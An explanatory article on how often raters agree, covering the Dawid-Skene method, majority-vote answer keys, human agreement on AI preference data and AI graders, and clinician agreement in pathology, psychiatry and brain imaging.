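1. Guess the answers. The majority opinion is a convenient start, and it makes 76 men positive, or 4.5%.
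2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate each reader's error rates. Reader 1 said no for 11 of the 76 men, a miss rate of 14.5%.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each man has the condition. A yes from a reader who rarely raises a false alarm now counts for more.
4. Recalculate the error rates from those probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this procedure the EM algorithm, for expectation-maximisation. Dawid and Skene describe it as slow but sure. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the probability in step 3 as

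$$P(z_i=k \mid y) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}$$

where $z_i$ is the hidden answer for item $i$, $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer, $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose right answer is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $l$ when the right answer is $k$. For each rater, these probabilities form a table known as a confusion matrix.

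Walter and Irwig's estimates for the X-ray readers changed as follows.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, from majority opinion | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| False alarms, final estimate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Missed cases, from majority opinion | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Missed cases, final estimate | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |

The final miss rates are higher because a man counts as healthy under the majority opinion whenever two readers miss his condition. The model allows for such misses, and its estimate of the share of men affected rises from 4.5% to 5.4%. It also gives the readers different weights. Under the final estimates, a man has about a 27% chance of having the condition if only reader 1 called him positive, and about a 6% chance if only reader 2 did.

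These data also show that the simple two-rater formula can give a high accuracy for readers who miss many cases. Readers 1 and 2 agreed on 93% of the men, which implies an accuracy of about 97%. That is close to their overall accuracy under the full model, roughly 98% and 95%. But most of the men were healthy, and the readers missed about a quarter and a third, respectively, of those who were not. An employer deciding whom to send for further tests would care far more about these misses than about overall accuracy. The estimates are also imprecise, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points for reader 1's miss rate.

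### What the Dawid-Skene method assumes

Two raters are normally too few for this method. Yes-no questions involve five unknowns: a false-alarm rate and a miss rate for each rater, and the share of items whose answer is yes. Walter and Irwig explain that two raters' answers provide only three independent counts. With three raters there are seven unknowns and seven counts, so the estimates become possible without further constraints. One way to manage with two raters is to assume that all four error rates are equal, as in the formula $a = p^2+(1-p)^2$.

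The method also requires raters' errors to be independent among cases with the same right answer. If two raters tend to misread the same X-rays, their extra agreement makes them look more accurate than they are, and a third reader who makes different mistakes may look less accurate than they are. Walter and Irwig note that reader 2's poor figures could have arisen this way. Testing for independence takes at least four raters, because three leave no spare data. Even with four, the test may have little power, and a poor fit can have other causes.

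The basic method treats all items with the same right answer as equally difficult. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD that lets difficulty vary by item. In GLAD, the probability that a rater labels an item correctly is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$, where $\alpha$ is the rater's ability and $\beta$ is how easy the item is. A good rater can therefore be less accurate on hard items than on easy ones.

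The two-solution problem also arises here, because swapping yes and no throughout the hidden answers, and changing the error rates to match, fits the data equally well. Starting from the majority opinion usually leads to the solution in which raters are mostly right. Pullin and colleagues' software uses a weak prior assumption that raters are right 60% of the time. Neither the starting point nor the prior is evidence that the raters are right.

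Error rates are also hard to estimate from small or incomplete datasets. In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists graded 45 patients on a four-point scale of fitness for surgery, and one of them did so three times. The model for these data has 60 error rates and 3 category shares to estimate. Pullin and colleagues point out that the EM algorithm often estimates such probabilities as exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely believable. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) adds that when raters skip many items, it is unclear whether the data determine a unique solution.

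Researchers can test the method on questions with known answers by hiding those answers from it. *BayesPath* (2026) applies a modified version to an AI model that identifies the organ in microscope slides of tissue, voting once for each view of a slide. Without the correct answers, the method identified the model's main confusions, such as mistaking heart for muscle. This is encouraging, although every slide in the test had one definite answer.

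The method returns a most likely answer for every item, even if the item has no single correct answer. *DAiSEE* (2016) labels video clips for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, and uses these answers as ground truth. Two viewers might reasonably read the same face differently, but the method would treat at least one as mistaken. Some later models allow for items without a single answer.

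### When the majority opinion is the answer key

Many evaluations use the majority label of several experts as the answer key. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that when experts disagree widely, scores against this key can't distinguish an expert from someone who labels at random.

An expert's choice of label can be modeled as the flip of a biased coin. Suppose a share $p_d$ of experts choose the majority label for each item. Another expert with similar training should choose it with about the same probability, so her expected score is $p_d$, however skilled she is. If three in five experts support each majority label, she can expect to score 60%, and her chance of scoring 80 or more on 100 items is about 1 in 60,000. If nine in ten support each label, that chance is 99%. As $p_d$ approaches one half, her expected score approaches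 that of a coin flip. In the extreme case, two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, and a coin flip will always match one of them.

Elangovan and colleagues compared accuracy at different levels of agreement, using 500 chest X-rays from a dataset called CheXpert. They took the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct labels, then scored three other radiologists and AI models against them. Averaged over the findings on the X-rays, the three radiologists' accuracy was 95% where the original five had been unanimous and 63% where they had split three to two. The gap between the radiologists and the AI models was also smaller where the five had split.

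| Radiologists behind the majority label | X-rays | Gemini 3 | Three other radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 62% | 67% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 77% | 90% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 72% | 98% |

Gemini 3 was 26 percentage points worse than a radiologist on the X-rays where the radiologists were unanimous, but a reader who saw only the results for three-to-two splits might conclude that it was nearly as good. Disagreement among the radiologists also made comparisons between AI models less reliable. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the split X-rays but worse on the unanimous ones.

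The claim that scores cannot separate an expert from a random labeller is strictly true only at an even split. At $p_d = 0.6$, the expert's expected score is 60% and the random labeller's is 50%. With 1,000 items, the standard error of each score is under 2 percentage points, so the difference would be clear. Chance can easily hide it in small samples, such as the 50 X-rays in the table.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of datasets suggests. For a set of around 200,000 mammograms and three sets of language data, Elangovan and colleagues had no separate experts to test, so they simulated one by drawing from the same labels that made up the answer key. The simulated expert was therefore bound to score about $p_d$. The real test of the theory is the three extra CheXpert radiologists, who scored 63%, close to the predicted 60%.

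A larger limit is that the argument measures how far a rater is from the majority, and the majority can be wrong. Elangovan and colleagues confine it to questions where the right answer is, explicitly or implicitly, the majority label. That fits questions of taste better than radiology, where a patient either has the condition or does not. If a better scan later showed which patients had it, a radiologist who had noticed what most of her colleagues missed would be marked right instead of wrong. The X-rays the panel disagreed on might then be the most useful for finding the most accurate radiologists.

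A faulty key can greatly understate an expert's advantage over guessing. The earlier equation for two raters of unequal accuracy shows this when the key is treated as the second rater. If the key is right on 60% of the disputed items, an expert who is right on 90% of them, with errors independent of the key's, will match it on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. A coin flip will match it on 50%. The expert is 40 percentage points more accurate than the coin but agrees with the key only 8 points more often.

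Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of expert agreement, especially when even the experts score poorly. This makes large gaps easier to see, but the unanimous items are probably easier and may include few positive cases. On the 162 unanimous X-rays, Gemini 3 scored far below the radiologists at detecting enlarged hearts by F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. However, only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

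## How often do people who compare AI outputs agree?

Developers often ask people to compare AI responses. In published datasets, two people who compare the same responses usually agree about 60% to 80% of the time. The rate depends on who the raters are, how much the responses differ in quality and how researchers count ties.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers usually train a model on such judgments with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater reads a prompt and two responses from an AI model and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each response a score that predicts the raters' choices. They then adjust the original model so that its responses get higher scores.

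Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, write as

$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a^+)-r(x,a^-))}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a^+$ is the response the rater chose, $a^-$ is the one the rater rejected, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

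If 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The model learns the same difference whether the other 30% have different tastes or clicked the wrong button. Developers often keep only the majority vote, which removes the minority's votes from the training data.

### Early agreement rates

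Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports average agreement of about 63% and calls it poor. The figure seems to measure agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, rather than among the crowdworkers. Anthropic did not filter crowdworkers by agreement, and had judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were.

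OpenAI reported higher rates in the same year. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, reports that the people who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test to find people who were good at spotting harmful outputs and sensitive to the preferences of different groups. A separate group of labellers, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

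*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports about 81% agreement between humans, with ties excluded. The 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models that ranged from LLaMA-13B to the much stronger GPT-4. That range probably raised agreement, because raters agree more easily when one answer is plainly bad.

How ties are counted could alone account for a gap as large as the one between 63% and 81%. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of responses. They pick the same winner in 50 pairs and opposite winners in 12. Both call a tie in 10 pairs, and only one calls a tie in the remaining 28. The raters agree on 60% of all pairs, but on 81% of the 62 pairs where both picked a winner.

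| How ties count | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Only exact matches count as agreement | 60% |
| Half credit when only one rater calls a tie | 74% |
| Pairs with any tie dropped | 81% |

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Two people can agree that one response is more helpful and the other is safer, yet disagree about which is better overall. Human agreement also varies with the type of task, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across the 11 instruction categories in *HREF* (2024).

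### What do raters disagree about?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement between raters in two datasets whose prompts came mainly from real users. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. In HelpSteer2, which had about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a rater's scores for the two responses in a pair as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

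A pair of responses counted as diverging if the raters disagreed about which was better, unless every rater either called a tie or had only a slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs where each response had a rater who significantly preferred it | 11% | 15% |

Even when the divergence rate is 39%, any two raters may disagree less often than that. If four raters, working independently, each choose the more popular response 90% of the time, any two of them will disagree on 18% of pairs of responses, but the four will split on 34%.

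To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging examples from each dataset and grouped the causes into ten categories. An example could have several causes, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
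| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. There is no correct length, and some people would want the longer answer. In another example, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server and the other imitated its command prompt, and the instruction could have meant either.

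Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. The categories support this, but they were inferred from the text of the prompts and responses. A rater who prefers the shorter answer might value concision or might not have finished reading the longer one. Applying the categories also took judgment, and when three of the researchers labelled 50 new examples from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58.

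If the conclusion is right, standard reward models are too confident. On average, one existing model, Skywork-Reward, gave its preferred response an 84% chance of winning when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and still gave it a 76% chance when most raters had called a tie. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained also gave similar scores to pairs on which raters disagreed and pairs on which they agreed. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to please one group of users even when raters were divided.

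### Would the same rater give the same answer again?

A rater's disagreement with the others reflects a stable taste only if the rater would make the same choice again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used in RLHF don't express a settled preference. They draw on survey research in which people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers.

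Ghafouri and colleagues tested the idea on PRISM, in which people score AI responses, and PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful a prompt is. Both datasets use a scale of about 100 points. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, then looked for similar prompts rated by the same person. Two prompts counted as similar if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. A pair counted as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more.

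By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. However, an appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 pairs. That rate is hard to reconcile with the 19.9%, but it is close to the 56.4% that the paper gives for the median PRISM rater.

Similar prompts are not a fair test of self-agreement here, because the responses can differ. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical responses. In the other 71, a person gave different scores to different responses, as raters should. The 44 pairs with the same prompt, response and model are much better evidence of instability. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so we can't use them to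 estimate how often people contradict themselves.

The PluriHarms result is based on only seven pairs of prompts, rated by 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the prompts in four of the pairs differ in ways that should affect the scores. In one of these pairs, both prompts ask how to win children's trust online, but one is about children under 12 and the other is about teenagers. On the three pairs they consider equivalent, raters' scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and more than 30 points in 17%.

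Even those three pairs may not be fully equivalent. Two of the prompts ask how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and their average scores were about 80 and 65. Random errors would tend to cancel out in an average, so raters probably responded to the wording or saw a real difference in danger. The result also depends on the 15-point threshold, which Ghafouri and colleagues chose because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences. In a bell-shaped distribution, about a third of differences exceed one standard deviation, however stable the ratings are.

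They also find that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. For that analysis, they measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied across prompts on the same theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. A careful rater who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones could therefore look inconsistent.

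Researchers could directly test whether people rate consistently by showing them the same prompt and response twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that this would add about 5% to the cost of a typical project.

### When several answers are acceptable

Raters with stable and compatible views can still appear to disagree if they have to pick one answer. For example, a user might ask when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so two raters might consider both dates acceptable. If each chose between them at random, they would agree only half the time.

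In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty people in Malaysia judged AI responses to 107 prompts on local topics such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt with three responses and could mark as many as they liked as acceptable. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority.

This figure is less striking than it seems because the participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The result shows that people often accept several answers, but not that they agree on which ones. Under a stricter test, 21.5% of prompts had two or more responses that all three people accepted, compared with about 18% expected from random acceptance.

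Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice always produces a winner, so it can make raters seem to share a preference. By the same reasoning, it can also make them seem to disagree. They didn't ask a comparison group to choose a single best response, so their study can't show how much disagreement a forced choice adds.

### Experts comparing professional work

Crowdworkers usually judge short chatbot responses. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations, asked professionals to judge finished work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. A task takes an experienced professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared an AI model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

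The experts agreed 70.8% of the time. That rate counts it as half an agreement when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier rates. Two people who chose at random among a win, a tie and a loss would score about 56% on this measure.

Haste is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement, and vague tasks probably explain little of it, since experts considered 89% of the tasks well specified. Even when a task is clear, experts can disagree about how much good formatting should make up for a small error. Patwardhan and colleagues note that experts often considered style, structure and appearance as well as correctness.

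Agreement was highest for the weaker AI models, because their work was easier to distinguish from a professional's and experts seldom preferred it. If AI work gets closer to professional quality, agreement may fall even if the tasks and the experts' standards stay the same. The experts could also sometimes guess the source of the work, since Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

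Patwardhan and colleagues didn't use kappa or alpha, on the grounds that the scores are ordered. But weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered scores, and either could have helped show how much of the agreement on weak models arose simply because nearly everyone preferred the human's work.

### Human agreement as a ceiling for automated graders

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than they agreed with one another. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes many studies that similarly treat the AI grader as one more annotator and measure how often it agrees with the humans. If two qualified people agree only 71% of the time, it seems unreasonable to expect a machine to agree with them more often.

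A grader can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose that for every pair of responses, 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time, but a grader that always picks the more popular response will agree with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time.

More generally, if people choose between two responses and agree at rate $a$, the best possible grader will match a random person at a rate between

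$$a \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The best achievable rate is at its lower limit if people are either unanimous or evenly split on every item, and at its upper limit if the majority is the same size on every item. For GDPval, ignoring ties, these limits are 71% and 82%, so the automated grader could be from 5 to about 17 percentage points below the best achievable rate.

Some AI graders agree with people more than people agree with one another. In *HREF*, the best version of a GPT-4 Turbo grader agreed with people 67.4% of the time, while people agreed with one another 67.0% of the time. The difference is clearer in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), in which 468 crowdworkers rated 900 AI responses. OpenAI's o3 model had an alpha of 0.583 with the average human score, while individual crowdworkers had an alpha of 0.320 with the average of the others. The researchers tended to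 side with o3 when they inspected cases where it disagreed with the crowdworkers.

When people barely agree with one another, showing that a model agrees with them about as well proves little. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) reports a test in which people compared 200 pairs of texts. Fleiss's kappa was 0.170 between people and 0.219 between people and GPT-4. The paper concludes that GPT-4 was a reasonable surrogate for human annotators. GPT-4 did match people about as well as they matched one another, but a kappa of 0.170 is not far above zero.

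The choice of measure also affects which AI judges pass. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI judges, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 reached the top tier after a further comparison based on kappa, which, unlike correlation, is lower when a judge is uniformly harsh.

An automated grader can also agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make different kinds of mistakes. If human errors are random, they largely cancel out when many people compare two AI models, but a bias in one automated grader affects every comparison in the same way, so adding comparisons doesn't remove it. OpenAI's grader agreed with the experts less often on work from capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models often favour their own responses.

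Agreement between people is a more informative benchmark when one group is more reliable than the other. Yan and colleagues found that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time and a group of AI annotators matched them about 64% of the time, though the experts may be wrong too.

### Creative writing

Readers' preferences in fiction may be predictable even though there is no answer key. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research from 1982 in which expert readers agreed closely when ranking prose and poetry. The benchmark itself uses 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts, and counts the story with more upvotes in each pair as the better one.

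Fein and colleagues removed pairs with similar vote counts, which makes the preferences clearer but the test easier. They also kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so its lead could not be due to having more time to collect votes. The best general-purpose AI judge they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. Reward models they trained on earlier votes from the same forum reached 78%.

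These rates are not directly comparable with agreement between two people. A vote total combines many readers' opinions, so it is less noisy than one reader's choice. Votes can also reflect humour, timing or an author's reputation. The totals don't record how individual readers would have ranked the two stories, so they don't provide a human agreement rate to compare with the 78%.

The reward model had learned to predict which stories the forum's readers would upvote, but it did much worse at predicting preferences about other writing. Fein and colleagues had AI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six crowdworkers preferred its top pick to its bottom pick only 56.4% of the time. On five other sets of writing comparisons, many of them involving edited AI text, its accuracy was 67% on one and between 47%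 and 54% on the rest.

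## How often do clinicians agree?

Agreement between clinicians ranges from almost perfect to no better than chance, depending on what they are judging and whether they all see the same evidence. It varies this much even though clinicians train for years and many of the cases they judge have a correct answer, at least in principle.

### Breast biopsies

Pathologists who examine breast tissue under a microscope usually place it in one of four categories. Benign tissue is harmless. Atypia means that some cells look abnormal but are not cancer. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells fill the milk ducts but have not spread beyond them. In invasive cancer, the cells have spread into the surrounding tissue.

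Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists from eight US states each diagnosed 60 biopsies from a set of 240, using one slide per case. Their diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis, set by a panel of three experts, 75.3% of the time overall but 48% when the reference diagnosis was atypia. Borgohain and Mariathas cite both figures as evidence that physicians disagree, but neither figure measures how often two pathologists matched each other.

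The panel's experts read every slide independently, then met to settle their disagreements. They were unanimous on 75% of the cases before any discussion. Each expert's first reading matched the eventual consensus 90.3% of the time overall and 80% of the time for atypia, but these figures are inflated because each expert helped to form the consensus. The researchers had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted what happened to patients any better than the participants' did. In 17 cases, the participants' most common diagnosis differed from the panel's, but using the participants' diagnosis as the reference instead hardly changed the results.

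The set was also harder than ordinary work because atypia made up 30% of the cases, compared with 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses in an ordinary mix of cases. But it would change 53.6% of atypia diagnoses to something less severe and 8.6% to something more severe, so it would confirm only about 38% of them. That is lower than 48% because benign biopsies are so common in practice that misreading even a small share of them as atypia produces a large share of all atypia diagnoses.

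Pathologists often recognised the difficult cases. They matched the panel 82% of the time when they did not want a second opinion and 63% when they did. Agreement varied less with caseload. It was 80% among pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week and 72% among those who read fewer than five. The study's design may also have caused some disagreement, because participants had no standard definitions and could not ask for the extra slides or stains they could request at work.

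### Reading the same slide twice

Forty-nine pathologists in the same project reread their 60 slides at least nine months later. The table compares their self-agreement with the other two kinds.

| Diagnosis | With the expert panel | With another pathologist | With their own earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |

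When pathologists reread a slide they had diagnosed as atypia, they repeated the diagnosis only 53% of the time, which is not much more often than two different pathologists agreed on one. Differences in personal standards therefore can't explain most of the disagreement, because it also appears when the same pathologist looks again. Even a careful pathologist could change a diagnosis, since a slide near the boundary could go either way and the pathologist's standards might shift over the nine months between readings.

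Self-agreement can be much higher. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged whether the level of a protein in a tumour exceeded a set cut-off, which helps doctors choose treatment. When they judged the same 15 samples on a second day, they repeated 95.9% of their answers for a cut-off of 1% and 91.4% for a cut-off of 50%. The comparison with atypia isn't entirely fair, because these pathologists had just been trained, had only two answers to choose from and may have remembered the samples.

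### Diagnosing the same patient twice

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, defines most disorders by lists of symptoms. Psychiatrists rarely have tissue samples to examine, and clinicians identify these symptoms mainly by talking to the patient. Before the fifth edition appeared in 2013, researchers tested its draft criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, in their usual way and without knowing any previous diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III* gives the time between the two interviews as four hours to two weeks.

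The trials produced reasonably precise kappas for 23 diagnoses, ranging from about 0 to 0.78.

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia | 0.78 |
| Autism spectrum disorder, in children | 0.69 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |
| Major depression, in adults | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 |
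| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, in adults | 0.00 |

Figures from one of the centres, in Houston, make the kappas easier to interpret. Clinicians there diagnosed major depression in 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25. This implies that when one clinician diagnosed depression, the other did too about 52% of the time. For PTSD, which they diagnosed in 42% of patients with a kappa of 0.69, the figure is about 82%.

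In the trials, a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good" and one of 0.20 to 0.39 as "questionable". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, objected that these standards were too low. It cited a study of children's skin lesions in which researchers called values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". Kappas in the trials also varied widely between centres. For bipolar I disorder, the kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, so a single figure may not describe how reliable a diagnosis is in general.

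A likely reason for the low kappa for major depression is that many patients had several disorders at once. Suppose one clinician diagnoses a veteran with PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. They agree only on PTSD, even if they noticed the same symptoms. New wording can't explain the low kappa, because the criteria for major depression had not changed from the previous edition.

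The patient's account can also change between interviews. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks. A patient might mention five symptoms in the first interview but only four in the second, because she has been sleeping better or because nobody asks about her sleep. Both clinicians could apply the criteria correctly to what they heard and still reach different diagnoses. In the biopsy study, by contrast, every pathologist saw the same slide.

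Patients may change their accounts between interviews, but researchers can remove this source of disagreement by having several raters judge a recording of one interview. *A Systematic Review of Sleep–Wake Disorder Diagnostic Criteria Reliability Studies* describes both repeated interviews and shared recordings, and warns that the choice can affect the estimate. In *Self-reported emotion regulation difficulties are associated with mood*, which used recordings of a structured interview, Fleiss's kappa was 0.85 for patients' main diagnoses. Earlier kappas for repeating the same kind of interview ranged from 0.35 to 0.94, depending on the diagnosis. But raters who judge a recording all hear answers to the same questions, so this design misses disagreement caused by clinicians asking different things. The DSM-5 trials did not have raters judge shared recordings, so they can't show how much of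 the disagreement came from patients' changing accounts.

### Brain scans and brain tissue

Clinicians agree closely when they read amyloid PET brain scans, and researchers can check their readings against brain tissue. In these scans, a radioactive tracer shows the amyloid plaques that build up in Alzheimer's disease, and a reader classifies each scan as positive or negative. The three experts in *Interrater agreement and variability in visual reading of [18F] flutemetamol PET images* disagreed on 25 of 192 scans, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83. *Prognostic value of Amyloid PET in Real-World Amnestic MCI* reports kappas of 0.88 and 0.90 for two specialists who read 145 scans by two methods.

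*Beta-amyloid imaging with florbetaben* compared readings of individual brain regions with tissue from the same regions. Readers identified 82 of the 106 regions that contained amyloid (77%) and 130 of the 138 that did not (94%). Overall, 87% of the readings were correct. The kappa between readers was 0.66, lower than in the other two studies, where different readers judged whole scans. We therefore can't assume that the experts with a kappa of 0.83 were right 87% of the time.

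In the hippocampus, readers identified only 57% of the regions where the tissue showed amyloid, probably because its anatomy makes it hard to image. When a scan fails to show plaques there, two readers could easily agree, wrongly, that the hippocampus is clear. Even the tissue shows only whether amyloid is present, not whether it caused the patient's memory problems.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI responses

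No lab test can show whether a chatbot gave good advice to someone in distress. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses to invented messages about mental health. Four AI models had each answered 90 messages, which varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. The psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. They had a written rubric, practised using it together for 90 minutes, and didn't know which model had written each response.

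The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across factors, and the pooled figure was 0.269. Low variation between responses may partly explain these low values, as an earlier section explained. For example, one psychiatrist's scores on the two harm factors averaged 4.73 and 4.78, which left little room for responses to differ.

The lowest ICC was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers whether a response makes the AI's limits clear. Its Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value as disagreement worse than chance, in which some psychiatrists scored a response low when another scored it high. But a steady difference in strictness can also produce a negative alpha. Rater C, the strictest psychiatrist, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Rater A's scores averaged 3.8. Alpha estimates chance agreement from pairs of scores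 drawn at random from the whole set, and both scores in a pair may come from C and match. Two scores for the same response always come from different psychiatrists, so alpha can fall below zero even if the psychiatrists never rank any responses in opposite orders. The ICC was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' rankings were, on average, weakly similar.

Jafari and colleagues measured how far the psychiatrists' scores for each response typically fell from its average score, to see where the psychiatrists differed most. Unlike the ICC, this measure doesn't depend on how much the responses differ from each other. The distance was 0.598 points for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues claim in their abstract that suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but the distance in their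 table is slightly higher for hallucinations, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk and disagree about how directive an AI model should be in a crisis.

### Is the disagreement principled?

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists after they had finished rating, and found a different clinical outlook in each.

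- Rater A put safety first, and generally approved of a response if it would not hurt anyone. A gave the highest scores overall, with an average of 4.19.
- Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. A safe but cold response could fail this test if it made the user close the chat. B's average was 3.76.
- Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI model can't see. C's average was 3.64.

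These outlooks help explain the scores for boundaries. C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user they came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if a response recommended professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement stems from principle rather than measurement error, and that more discussion would not resolve it. They also warn that if the psychiatrists talked until they agreed, their scores might reflect conformity instead of independent judgment.

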